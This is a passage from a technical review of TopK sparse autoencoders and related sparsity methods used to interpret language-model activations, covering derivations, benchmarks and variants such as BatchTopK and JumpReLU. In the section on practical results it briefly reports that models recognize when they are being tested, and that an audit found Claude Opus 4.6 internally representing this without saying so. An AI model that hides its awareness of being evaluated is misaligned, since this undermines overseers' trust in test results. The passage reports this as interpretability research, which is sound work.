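In the example, $r$ is (0, 0, −1). It is perpendicular to both survivors' columns, so their encoder weights don't change. The gradients for the columns are (0, 0, −12) and (0, 0, −6). Training subtracts a small multiple of each gradient. With a multiple of 0.01, the columns become (1, 0, 0.12) and (0, 1, 0.06). If the offset stays fixed, the reconstruction of the same input now recovers 0.9 of the missing 1.

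The third latent already pointed exactly along the part of the input missing from the reconstruction. But its value of 1 was too small for TopK to keep, so this input did not change its weights. Training instead reduced the error by giving each of the two kept latents a small component along the third coordinate.

### What TopK replaced

As the earlier derivation showed, the L1 penalty in the baseline autoencoder lowers every active value by $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=1$, a latent that should be 5 becomes 4.5, one that should be 1 becomes 0.5, and any that should be 0.5 or less becomes zero. Some papers halve the squared error, in which case the same penalty subtracts 1 and the 5 becomes 4. Either way, weak features lose a larger share of their value than strong ones. TopK has no such penalty, so the latents it keeps can retain their full values.

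The penalty also controls L0 only indirectly. To get an average of 32 active latents, researchers have to try several values of $\lambda$, whereas with TopK they set k to 32. Halving every latent's value and doubling the length of every dictionary column would also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or making anything sparser. Researchers prevent this by holding the columns at length one or by including their length in the penalty. TopK needs neither remedy, though Gao and colleagues found that fixing the columns' length still lowered the error slightly.

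"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" also measured activation shrinkage. It kept a trained autoencoder's dictionary and choice of active latents fixed, then searched for the activation values that gave the best reconstruction. In ReLU autoencoders, the best values were larger on average than the encoder's. In TopK autoencoders, the corrections were smaller and went equally in both directions. Correcting the values closed only part of the gap in reconstruction between the two types, so the ReLU autoencoders must also have chosen worse latents or learned a worse dictionary.

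### The origin in image recognition

TopK autoencoders are older than today's language models. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, trained them on small images of handwritten digits, toys and natural scenes. Their encoder and decoder shared one matrix, and the selection was the only nonlinear step, so the output is a linear function of the input once the selected units are fixed. They suggested selecting units either by sorting the values or by adjusting a threshold until k of them remain. The second method is close to the integral control described earlier. Simple classifiers did better with the resulting codes than with codes from several rival methods of the time.

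On the digits, the hidden units learned small, local fragments of pen strokes with $k=100$ and longer strokes, which were more useful to a simple classifier, with $k=40$.

Makhzani and Frey also proved a condition under which selecting the k best matches finds the right units. Suppose an input is exactly a sum of k dictionary columns of length one, with strengths from $z_1$ (the largest) down to $z_k$. Let $\mu$ be the largest overlap between any two columns, measured as the absolute value of their dot product. The selection is correct whenever

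$$k\mu\le\frac{z_k}{2z_1}.$$

This holds because a column in the sum matches the input with a value of at least $z_k-k\mu z_1$, while any other column reaches at most $k\mu z_1$. The earlier example in which TopK chose a wrong unit fails the condition badly. Its largest overlap was 0.8, $k$ was 2 and the strengths were 10 and 5, so the left side is 1.6 and the right side is 0.25.

When the dictionary is large, the guarantee covers very few features. The language model GPT-2 small has a width of 768 dimensions, and among 32,768 directions in that space, at least one pair must overlap by about 0.036, however well the directions are spread out. The guarantee then covers at most 14 equally strong features, whereas Gao and colleagues often used a k of 32 or 128. TopK can still work beyond this limit, because the proof covers the worst case and an encoder with its own weights can learn to compensate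 for some overlaps.

### TopK on language models in 2024

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, brought the method to language models in 2024. They trained autoencoders on activations from GPT-2 small and a family of models that included GPT-4, taking them from a layer about three-quarters or five-sixths of the way through each network.

With the same number of active latents, TopK reconstructed the vectors more accurately than ReLU with an L1 penalty, and the gap grew with dictionary size. Two other designs, both meant to avoid shrinkage, also beat the ReLU baseline. One of them, the gated autoencoder, reconstructed about as well as TopK. TopK did best overall when Gao and colleagues fed the reconstructions back into the language model and measured how well it still predicted the next token.

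Gao and colleagues also tested whether simple text patterns could predict when a latent would be active. The patterns caught a share of activations more than 1.5 times as large for TopK as for ReLU, and were only slightly more prone to false alarms for TopK. The researchers took this as evidence that TopK removes weak activations that have little to do with a latent's main meaning.

Reconstruction improved predictably with the number of latents $n$ and with k. For GPT-4, the error followed

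$$L(n,k)=e^{-0.50+0.26\ln k-0.017\ln n-0.042\ln k\,\ln n}+e^{-1.32-0.085\ln k},$$

where an error of 1 is what one would get by always guessing the average activation vector. With 131,072 latents and $k=32$, the formula gives 0.42. Quadrupling the number of latents lowers this to 0.37, and so does doubling k. The last term doesn't depend on $n$, so at $k=32$ no dictionary, however large, would bring the error below about 0.20. Gao and colleagues suggest that part of an activation vector may be unstructured noise. They found that the formula holds only while k is far below the number of dimensions.

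The largest autoencoder in "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. By an older measure, which uses setting the activations to zero as its baseline, the autoencoder preserved 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. Setting the activations to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure.

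At this size, even finding the k largest values became an engineering problem. The team split the dictionary into 512 parts, so the processors had to exchange their largest values to find the top k overall. To save time, the team limited how many values each processor could send. Updating the learned weights for the selected latents took little compute, but the processors still had to compute a value for every latent before discarding almost all of them.

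### Dead latents

A latent that is never among the k largest activations receives no gradient, so it may never improve enough to be selected. Makhzani and Frey saw this with $k=15$ on the digits. In the first passes through the data, a few hidden units each became active for a group of similar images, and the others stopped learning. To prevent this, they started with $k=100$, so that every unit could be trained, and lowered k steadily to 15 over the first half of training.

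Dead latents are a bigger problem in large dictionaries. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not activated for 10 million tokens. Without steps to prevent this, up to 90% of the latents died in a 2-million-latent autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small. Latents die in ReLU autoencoders too, because ReLU also passes no gradient to a latent whose value before ReLU is negative. The baselines in the 2024 comparison had few dead latents largely because the researchers restarted dead ones several times during training.

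For TopK, two changes made most of the difference. At the start of training, Gao and colleagues pointed each latent's encoder weights in the same direction as its dictionary column. They also added an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which trains dead latents to rebuild whatever the active ones missed. If $e=x-\hat{x}$ is the missing part and $\hat{e}$ is its reconstruction from the most strongly driven dead latents, typically 512 of them, the full loss is

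$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\tfrac{1}{32}\lVert e-\hat{e}\rVert_2^2.$$

In the example with four latents, the missing part is (0, 0, 1). If the fourth latent were dead, the second term would give it a gradient, and its column (0, 0.6, 0.8) would tilt toward the third coordinate. AuxK increased training compute by about 10%. Only 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent autoencoder were dead.

AuxK does part of what Abdelrahman and colleagues' threshold rule does for model Kenyon cells, but it directly helps only latents that have been silent for millions of tokens. In Gao and colleagues' autoencoders, the logarithm of each latent's activation frequency roughly followed a bell curve, so some latents were active many times as often as others.

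### Newer benchmarks

Most of the 2024 comparisons measured reconstruction, but a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee meaningful latents. With $k=1$ and an unlimited dictionary, for example, an autoencoder could reconstruct every possible activation vector by storing each one as its own latent, without explaining any of them.

*SAEBench* (2025) therefore added tests of the latents themselves. One checks whether a few latents can predict a known property of the text. Another checks whether a latent for something general fails to activate when a more specific latent activates instead. The accompanying collection has 252 autoencoders for two small language models, covering seven architectures, including TopK, each at three dictionary sizes and six levels of sparsity. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) evaluated the whole collection and reports two kinds of hidden problems: latents that mix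 several concepts and latents that duplicate one another.

Tests of sparse autoencoders on language models are indirect because nobody knows the models' true features. Synthetic data avoids this problem because researchers choose the features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides such data, with realistic correlations between features, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used it to compare TopK with three other architectures: BatchTopK, which distributes active latents across a batch of inputs; JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent; and Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones. The match to the true features is measured by average cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match.

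| Architecture | Variance explained, k = 20 | Variance explained, k = 100 | Match to true features, k = 20 | Match to true features, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.947 | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.891 | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.889 | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.840 | 0.309 | 0.375 |

TopK did best on every measure, and by a wide margin on the match to the true features. The training settings came from the same paper's earlier synthetic experiment, so the other architectures might do better with settings chosen for this benchmark. SynthSAEBench describes BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art, and its own experiments compared five types of autoencoder, but not plain TopK. In those experiments, an autoencoder based on matching pursuit, an older method of sparse coding, explained the most variance but had poor latents.

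*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends comparing any new design with versions in which part of the network stays frozen during training. One version has a frozen encoder and a trainable decoder, similar to the division in the mushroom body. If an autoencoder scores no better than its frozen version, its score is no evidence that the encoder learned anything useful.

### Where researchers use TopK

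Researchers still commonly use TopK to study what a model has learned. In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) used it to study a Japanese-English language model with 1.8 billion parameters at six stages of training. They trained a new autoencoder for each stage, with 32,768 latents and $k=32$. Each autoencoder took about an hour to train on two graphics processors.

Early on, most latents responded to apparently random fragments in both languages. By the middle of training, more were specific to English or Japanese, and many responded to a single word. Later, latents that responded to both languages became common again, but these captured shared meanings, such as text that defines a term. Inaba and colleagues concluded that the model learned each language separately before linking the two. They sorted all the latents by language automatically but judged the meanings by hand,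 for only the first 100 latents at each stage.

The method also works outside language. *Mind the Tail* (2026) applied TopK and AuxK to an image model to choose training data. A June post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders as "a valuable tool" and introduces a version that averages over turns of a conversation.

### Latents that change with the random seed

Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same activations can produce different dictionaries. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained TopK autoencoders with $k=64$ on three small language models, using three to five random seeds each time. They counted two latents from different runs as the same if each was the other's closest match and their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 1.1 to 3.9% of latents met both conditions.

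The autoencoders were trained on only 1.5 million different tokens, repeated dozens of times. Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder used more than 25,000 times as many tokens. More data might make the dictionaries agree better, so the 1 to 4% figure may not be typical of all TopK autoencoders.

Borobia and colleagues mainly wanted to know which latents survive when a language model is pruned, meaning that many of its weights are deleted. After light pruning, 50 to 80% of the latents still had a match, far more than between seeds. They concluded that pruning, not variation between training runs, caused the changes they measured. However, if both autoencoders in a comparison started from the same random weights, that could explain part of the agreement.

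Different sets of latents can also describe the same information. In a plane, one training run might learn a horizontal and a vertical direction while another learns the two diagonals. No direction from one run matches a direction from the other, but both pairs cover the whole plane. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a study of TopK and four other types of sparse autoencoder, reports that the subspaces covered by groups of features recur from seed to seed even though the individual features don't.

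The wiring onto Kenyon cells also varies from fly to fly, but this doesn't harm the fly, because its output synapses learn from whichever cells it has. Variation in latents between training runs matters more to interpretability researchers, who want to claim that a latent corresponds to something in the language model and isn't an accident of one run.

### Weak results on practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 studying sparse autoencoders, according to Neel Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team then published negative results from practical tasks and turned to other methods. In December 2025, it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. In one example from Nanda's talk, about models that recognize when someone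 is testing them, the method that worked was subtracting a model's activations on one prompt from its activations on another, which doesn't require a dictionary.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar shift. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had long aimed to break models down completely into interpretable parts but now favors research that can help safety work within about 18 months. One newer tool replaces the list of active latents with ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and a second to rebuild the vector from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Anthropic used this method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model internally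 represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.

These decisions reflect what two teams found useful and apply to sparse autoencoders in general. They are not evidence that another activation function would have done better than TopK.

### Whether a learned dictionary is necessary

A more basic objection is that language models may already contain a usable dictionary. Each layer has a block of neurons called an MLP, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's state, scaled by its activation. A latent in a sparse autoencoder contributes to the reconstruction in the same way, through its dictionary column. If individual neurons have clear meanings, researchers could study them directly and avoid the reconstruction error and the dependence on a random seed.

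Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons have one main job when their positive and negative activations are counted separately. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. These percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

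Earlier studies mostly looked at the text that activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds both to the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to the writer of the fourth Gospel, which seem unrelated. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

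In their second article, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons could steer a model's behavior about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders for tracing how a model arrives at an output.

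Not everyone accepts the broader claim. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the sparsity of a model's MLP neurons by in effect applying TopK to them directly, without an autoencoder. The model sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, known as experts. For each token, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in those experts in each layer (7.8%) and silenced the rest. The model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

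*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended that experiment from one model to 23 and measured how many neurons each model needed to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore use a smaller share of their neurons and still leave researchers far more active neurons to explain. Gao and colleagues (2024) had found a related problem with TopK autoencoders, which needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error on larger language models at a fixed k.

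## Letting the number of active latents vary

With k set to 64, a TopK autoencoder uses 64 latents for every token, including the marker that many language models place at the start of a text. The marker is always the same, so it carries very little information. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder that could vary the number of latents per token. It used very few for this marker but more than 80 for some other tokens. A fixed k therefore uses unnecessary latents on simple inputs and too few on complex ones.

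### When k is wrong

Researchers usually treat k as a trade-off between better reconstruction, with more active latents, and easier interpretation, with fewer. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that k has a correct value, and that an autoencoder trained with a different one learns the wrong features. They tested this on synthetic activation vectors. Most of their autoencoders used BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number of active latents, so k did not have to be a whole number.

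Their smallest test had five perpendicular features, each present in 40% of inputs, so an average input contained two. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. With $k=2$, the autoencoder learned all five features exactly. The researchers then started another autoencoder at this solution and trained it with $k=1.8$, and the dictionary columns for the other four features each gained a component of the first. This component was negative when the first feature instead tended to be absent if the others were present, and the columns did not mix when the features were uncorrelated.

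The negative components could be a particular problem in language models, because most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component for Harry Potter. Researchers who amplified such a latent to steer a model would also push the model in a direction that may be meaningless.

A larger test used 50 features, with 11 present on average. At $k=5$, every latent mixed several features, and the latents for the most common features were among the worst. At $k=18$, some latents mixed features, but many were correct.

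When k is too low, latents mix features because doing so improves the reconstruction. Suppose there are two perpendicular features, each with a strength of 1. The first occurs alone in 40% of inputs, both occur in another 40%, and neither occurs in the rest. With $k=1$, a correct dictionary leaves out one feature whenever both are present, which gives a squared error of 1 on those inputs and 0.4 on average. If the first latent's column is instead tilted to contain the first and second features in a ratio of 0.6 to 0.4, with its length kept at one, the error is 0.31 when the first feature is alone and 0.08 when both are present. The average falls to 0.15, so training favors the tilted column.

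The same thing happened in the test with 50 features. At $k=5$, the trained autoencoder's error was 2.73, while the correct dictionary's was 4.88. So if $k$ is too low, comparing autoencoders by their reconstruction at the same L0 can favor a wrong dictionary over the correct one. This weakens many comparisons between architectures, including several in this section.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when k is too low, some small tilt always lowers the error of a correct dictionary. The proof covers an autoencoder without learned offsets, where the helpful tilt is always toward the missing feature, even if the two features rarely occur together. The proof therefore doesn't explain the negative components, or why uncorrelated features did not mix. The autoencoders in the experiments did have offsets, which probably accounts for the difference. An offset can supply the average amount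 of a missing feature, so the columns capture only how that amount varies with the other features.

### Finding a better k

The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the dictionary itself. If two perpendicular columns each gain a component of 0.3 of the same feature, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.09. The proposed measure averages the size of this similarity over all pairs of the $n$ columns:

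$$c_{\mathrm{dec}}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(d_i,d_j)\right|.$$

Researchers would train autoencoders with several values of k and compare this average. On the synthetic data with 50 features, the average was lowest when k was 11, the correct value.

The two researchers then trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that predicted properties of the text from only a few latents also did best at an L0 near 200. Most of the public autoencoders they checked had an L0 below 100, and the TopK studies described earlier often used a k between 32 and 128. These values may still be right, because the best k depends on the model and the size of the dictionary. For example, when the synthetic autoencoder had only 25 latents for the 50 features, its best k was about 7.6.

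The measure is better at ruling out a k that is too low than at finding the best one. In one layer of Gemma, it hardly changed over a wide range of k. Testing many values of k also requires training many autoencoders. An automatic search that lowered k during training worked well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on real language models.

The search for the right $k$ has to start high. An autoencoder that began with $k=20$ and moved gradually to 11 learned the correct features, but one that began with $k=2$ never fully recovered. Makhzani and Frey's schedule for preventing dead latents also started with a high $k$ and lowered it.

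A single k may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others mixed more features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this L0 was too low for some latents and too high for others.

### BatchTopK: one cutoff for many inputs

Bussmann and colleagues changed TopK to select active latents across a batch instead of separately for each input. For a batch of $B$ inputs, BatchTopK keeps the $kB$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. The table shows an example with two inputs, four latents and $k=2$.

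| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Latent values | 9, 7, 6, 1 | 8, 2, 1, 0 |
| TopK keeps | 9, 7 | 8, 2 |
| BatchTopK keeps | 9, 7, 6 | 8 |

TopK has to keep two values for each input, so it keeps B's 2 and drops A's 6. BatchTopK ranks all eight values together and keeps 9, 8, 7 and 6. Both methods use four latents in total. If the dictionary columns are perpendicular and have length one, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped values, which is 38 for TopK and 6 for BatchTopK.

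*VFUSE* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to proteins, writes the BatchTopK rule as a cutoff at the $kB$th largest value, which is 6 in this batch. TopK has a separate cutoff for each input. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes the same difference in terms of optimization, where TopK has one multiplier per input and BatchTopK has one for the whole batch. As in the earlier account of k-winners-take-all, TopK adjusts the multiplier for each input until k latents are active. BatchTopK's single multiplier holds only the average count constant, so the count for each input can vary.

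The batch rule makes an input's active latents depend on the other inputs in the batch. To avoid this after training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the rule with a fixed threshold, the average of the smallest surviving value from each of many batches. If those values were 6, 5 and 4 in three batches, the threshold would be 5.

A fixed threshold doesn't guarantee an average of k active latents, but in practice the average can stay close. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) set a target of 64 for BatchTopK autoencoders on eight language models, using a threshold tracked during training, and measured averages between 63.0 and 65.2. The average could still differ on text very unlike the training data.

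The number of latents BatchTopK keeps for an input depends on the input's strength as well as its complexity. If B's values were four times as large, at 32, 8, 4 and 0, BatchTopK would keep two latents for each input. A would lose its third latent even though neither input had become simpler or more complex. Rescaling all activation vectors to the same length, as Gao and colleagues did, removes part of this effect.

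Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, with k set to 16, 32 or 64. At the same average L0, BatchTopK generally reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK, and the language models predicted text better from its reconstructions. They did not test whether its latents were easier for people to interpret. TopK did better than BatchTopK in the synthetic comparison described earlier, so sharing latents across a batch may not always help.

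*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still trains all its autoencoders with BatchTopK, then applies a fixed threshold afterward. Shi and colleagues point out that when the number of active latents is limited, one latent for a combination of two properties uses up less of the limit than a separate latent for each. Matryoshka autoencoders also use BatchTopK, but they change this incentive by having to reconstruct the input from smaller parts of the dictionary as well as from the whole.

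### JumpReLU: a threshold for each latent

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. A latent with value $z_i$ outputs

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}(z_i)=\begin{cases}z_i & \text{if } z_i>\theta_i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A plain ReLU latent can also have a threshold if its offset is negative, but the offset then shrinks every output. With an offset of −3, ReLU turns a value of 5 into 2, while JumpReLU with a threshold of 3 leaves it at 5. According to Shi and colleagues, the gated autoencoder in the 2024 comparisons is equivalent to an encoder that uses JumpReLU if its two encoders share their weights.

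To keep the code sparse, training adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent. On any particular input, a tiny change in a threshold usually has no effect, so the ordinary gradient is zero. Averaged over all possible inputs, however, the loss changes smoothly, because moving the threshold changes the share of inputs that exceed it. The average loss $\bar{\mathcal L}$ has the gradient

$$\frac{\partial \bar{\mathcal L}}{\partial\theta_i}=\left(\bar I_i-\lambda\right)p_i(\theta_i),$$

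where $\bar I_i$ is how much an activation right at the threshold reduces the squared error on average, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is how densely the latent's values are packed there. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this gradient from the values that fall within a narrow window around the threshold.

A latent's threshold settles where the benefit of barely activating it equals the penalty. If the latent's column has length one and is perpendicular to all the others, an activation of size $\theta$ reduces the squared error by $\theta^2$, so with $\lambda=9$ the threshold would settle at 3. If many of the values near 3 come from other features that overlap with the latent's direction, activating it helps less, and the threshold rises. Latents can therefore have different thresholds even though the penalty is the same.

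In JumpReLU, the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ stays constant during training, and the thresholds stay constant afterward. Neither the number of active latents per input nor its average is fixed, so researchers usually have to try several values of $\lambda$ to reach a chosen L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also describe a version that penalizes the squared relative difference between the number of active latents and a target.

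Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU with TopK on Gemma 2 9B, using about 131,000 latents and 8 billion training tokens. At the same L0, the language model predicted text from JumpReLU's reconstructions at least as well as from TopK's, and often slightly better. Five human raters found the two types of latent similarly interpretable. JumpReLU also doesn't have to rank the latents, which makes training more efficient. The researchers call JumpReLU a "mild improvement" over existing methods.

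The comparison with BatchTopK depends on how many latents are active. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK did better on GPT-2 small in every test. On Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed activations more accurately at all three values of $k$ but led to better text prediction only at $k=16$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested much higher values. They found that BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed similarly at low L0, but at high L0, classifiers that read a few latents did much better with JumpReLU.

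Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that separate thresholds explain this advantage, because a single threshold can't correct both a latent that is active too often and one that is active too rarely. The JumpReLU thresholds did vary more as L0 rose. On synthetic data, many different penalties also led to an L0 near the correct value of 11. These autoencoders used a later training method from Anthropic, with a different sparsity penalty, so the original version might not do this.

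*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states that JumpReLU's advantage over TopK is that the number of active features can vary from token to token. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) introduces BiJumpReLU, which applies a threshold in both directions, so strongly negative values can also be active. The TopK equivalent, AbsTopK, ranks entries by absolute value and keeps their signs. With $k=2$, TopK keeps 5 and 3 from 5, −4, 3 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps 5 and −4.

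### Choosing k for each input

Another approach estimates how many latents an input needs and then applies TopK with that number. Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, base the estimate on how complex the text is. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate passages from 0 to 10 on qualities such as vocabulary, sentence structure and density of ideas. They then trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries, to predict the rating from a language model's activation vector for the last token. With their default settings, a predicted score $c$ gives

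$$k(c)=20+\frac{300}{1+e^{-6(c/10-0.5)}}.$$

A passage with a predicted complexity score of 3.18 is allowed 95 latents, and one with a score of 9.19 is allowed 298. Only 242 latents became active for the second passage, presumably because no others had positive values, so k, the number allowed, is a maximum. The method fixes the relationship between predicted complexity and k.

On test passages for Gemma-2-2B, k ranged from 96 to 291 and averaged 214. Yao and colleagues report that AdaptiveK reconstructed activations better than seven other designs at comparable sparsity. Those designs included TopK and BatchTopK but not JumpReLU. All the autoencoders in this comparison were trained on only 250,000 activation vectors, one from the end of each passage. SAEBench used 500 million tokens, and the ranking could change with that much data.

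The complexity score also measures the number of features present only indirectly, because GPT-4.1-mini rated whole passages, while the autoencoder reconstructs the activation vector for one token. Even the ratings were only moderately predictable, with a correlation of 0.72 between them and the probe's predictions on Pythia-70M.

Yao and colleagues present AdaptiveK as a way to avoid training a separate autoencoder for each k. One AdaptiveK run took 11,084 minutes, compared with 13,955 for one TopK run, and researchers often train TopK with several values of k. AdaptiveK varies the number of active latents by input, but someone still has to choose the range of k, and the method doesn't show which average is correct. Raising the maximum from 320 to 640 increased the average k from 214 to 415 and the explained variance from 74% to 79%.

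Other methods use the latent values themselves to set the number of active latents. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) uses sparsemax. In its standard form, sparsemax subtracts the same cutoff from every value and sets negative results to zero, with the cutoff chosen so that the remaining values add up to 1. This fixes total activity but lets the number of active latents vary, as does the integral controller described earlier that has a target for summed output.

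*Research Report*, a forum post about a small model trained on Othello games, describes an earlier method that repeatedly removes values that are small compared with the others, so multiplying every value by the same number doesn't change which ones remain. The test counted latents that accurately indicated whether a given square was empty or whose piece was on it, out of 180 possible combinations of square and state. The best autoencoder using this method had 43 such latents, compared with 34 for ordinary TopK and 29 for an autoencoder with a standard sparsity penalty.

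A "leaky" TopK did slightly better, with 45. It used a fixed k but left latents outside the top k with a very small value instead of zero. None of the leaky autoencoders had dead latents, whereas 15.1% of the latents were dead in the best ordinary TopK autoencoder. The improvement over TopK therefore doesn't have to come from varying k. The author did not consider the results strong evidence, because the search for good settings relied partly on guesswork.

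### Controlling how often each latent is active

The methods so far choose which latents are active on each input. Bias adaptation instead controls how often each latent is active across many inputs, much as homeostatic tuning does in model Kenyon cells. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called Group Bias Adaptation, in which ordinary training adjusts the weights and a separate rule adjusts each latent's encoder offset, or bias $b_i$, every 50 steps.

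The rule first measures the share of recent tokens $\hat p_i$ on which latent $i$ had a positive value, then compares it with a target rate $p_i^*$:

$$b_i\leftarrow\begin{cases}\max(b_i-\gamma_-r_i,\,-1) & \text{if }\hat p_i>p_i^*,\\ \min(b_i+\gamma_+\bar r,\,0) & \text{if }\hat p_i<10^{-6}.\end{cases}$$

Here $r_i$ is the latent's highest recent value, or zero if it had no positive value, and $\bar r$ is the average of this value over the latents in its group that were active. The constants $\gamma_-$ and $\gamma_+$ set the step sizes. Suppose a latent with a target of 1% is active on 3% of tokens, and it has a bias of −0.2 and a highest recent value of 0.5. If $\gamma_-$ is 0.1, its bias falls to −0.25. A latent that is almost never active gets a higher bias, so it can activate and learn again.

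The rule doesn't change a latent's bias if the latent's rate is between one in a million and the target. The target therefore works more like a maximum than a rate that every latent must reach. A latent for a very common feature can still stay above its target, because the bias can't fall below −1.

Features differ widely in how often they occur, so Chen and colleagues divide the latents into ten groups and give each group a target activation rate. The targets fall from 10% to 0.1%, by the same factor from each group to the next. If every latent were active at its target rate, about 1,600 of the 66,000 latents in their experiments would be active per token on average. The actual number was probably much lower, since the method performed about as well as TopK with $k=300$.

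Those experiments used activations from three layers of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B and 100 million training tokens. At the same average number of active latents, Group Bias Adaptation reconstructed activations about as accurately as TopK and better than an L1 penalty. It also did better than a version with a single target for all latents. Increasing the number of groups beyond ten changed the results little, but lowering the highest target to 5% made reconstructions worse. Chen and colleagues recommend a highest target between 10% and 50%.

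They also trained each type of autoencoder with three random seeds. Latents from Group Bias Adaptation matched across seeds more often than latents from TopK. The L1 penalty gave more consistent latents than Group Bias Adaptation in three of four comparisons. These comparisons covered at most the top 0.3% of latents, or about 200, chosen for their unusually strong activations, so they don't show whether the rest of the dictionary was consistent.

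Chen and colleagues prove that training the version with a single target can recover all the true features if the data follow their statistical model, which treats each activation vector as a sum of a few features with nonnegative strengths. The proof also requires further conditions on how the features occur, and language models may not meet these conditions.

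## Artificial networks that copy the fly's competition

Some artificial networks copy the mushroom body, with a winner-take-all step in place of the APL neuron. They are used to search for similar items, represent words or learn to recognize images. Most of the networks in this section select their active units by the TopK rule, though none is a sparse autoencoder. Some of the experiments test what this selection contributes.

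### Similarity search and word meanings

In 2017, Sanjoy Dasgupta, Charles Stevens and Saket Navlakha turned the fly's odor circuit into a method for similarity search, which finds the stored items most like a new one. The method multiplies an item's list of numbers by a fixed random matrix with more outputs than inputs. A winner-take-all step then keeps exactly the k largest outputs, which form the item's code, or hash. Similar items tend to share winners, so a computer can compare the codes instead of the items. Liang, Ryali and colleagues (2021), in *Can a Fruit Fly Learn Word Embeddings?*, tested the method on word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words' meanings. They compared it with the standard method, which shrinks the list and records only whether each output is positive or negative. With GloVe embeddings, the fly's method agreed better with human ratings of word similarity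 on all six sets of word pairs, at all six code lengths. With word2vec embeddings and the shortest codes, the standard method did better on four of the six sets. Because the fly's method also expands the list instead of shrinking it, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the winner-take-all step.

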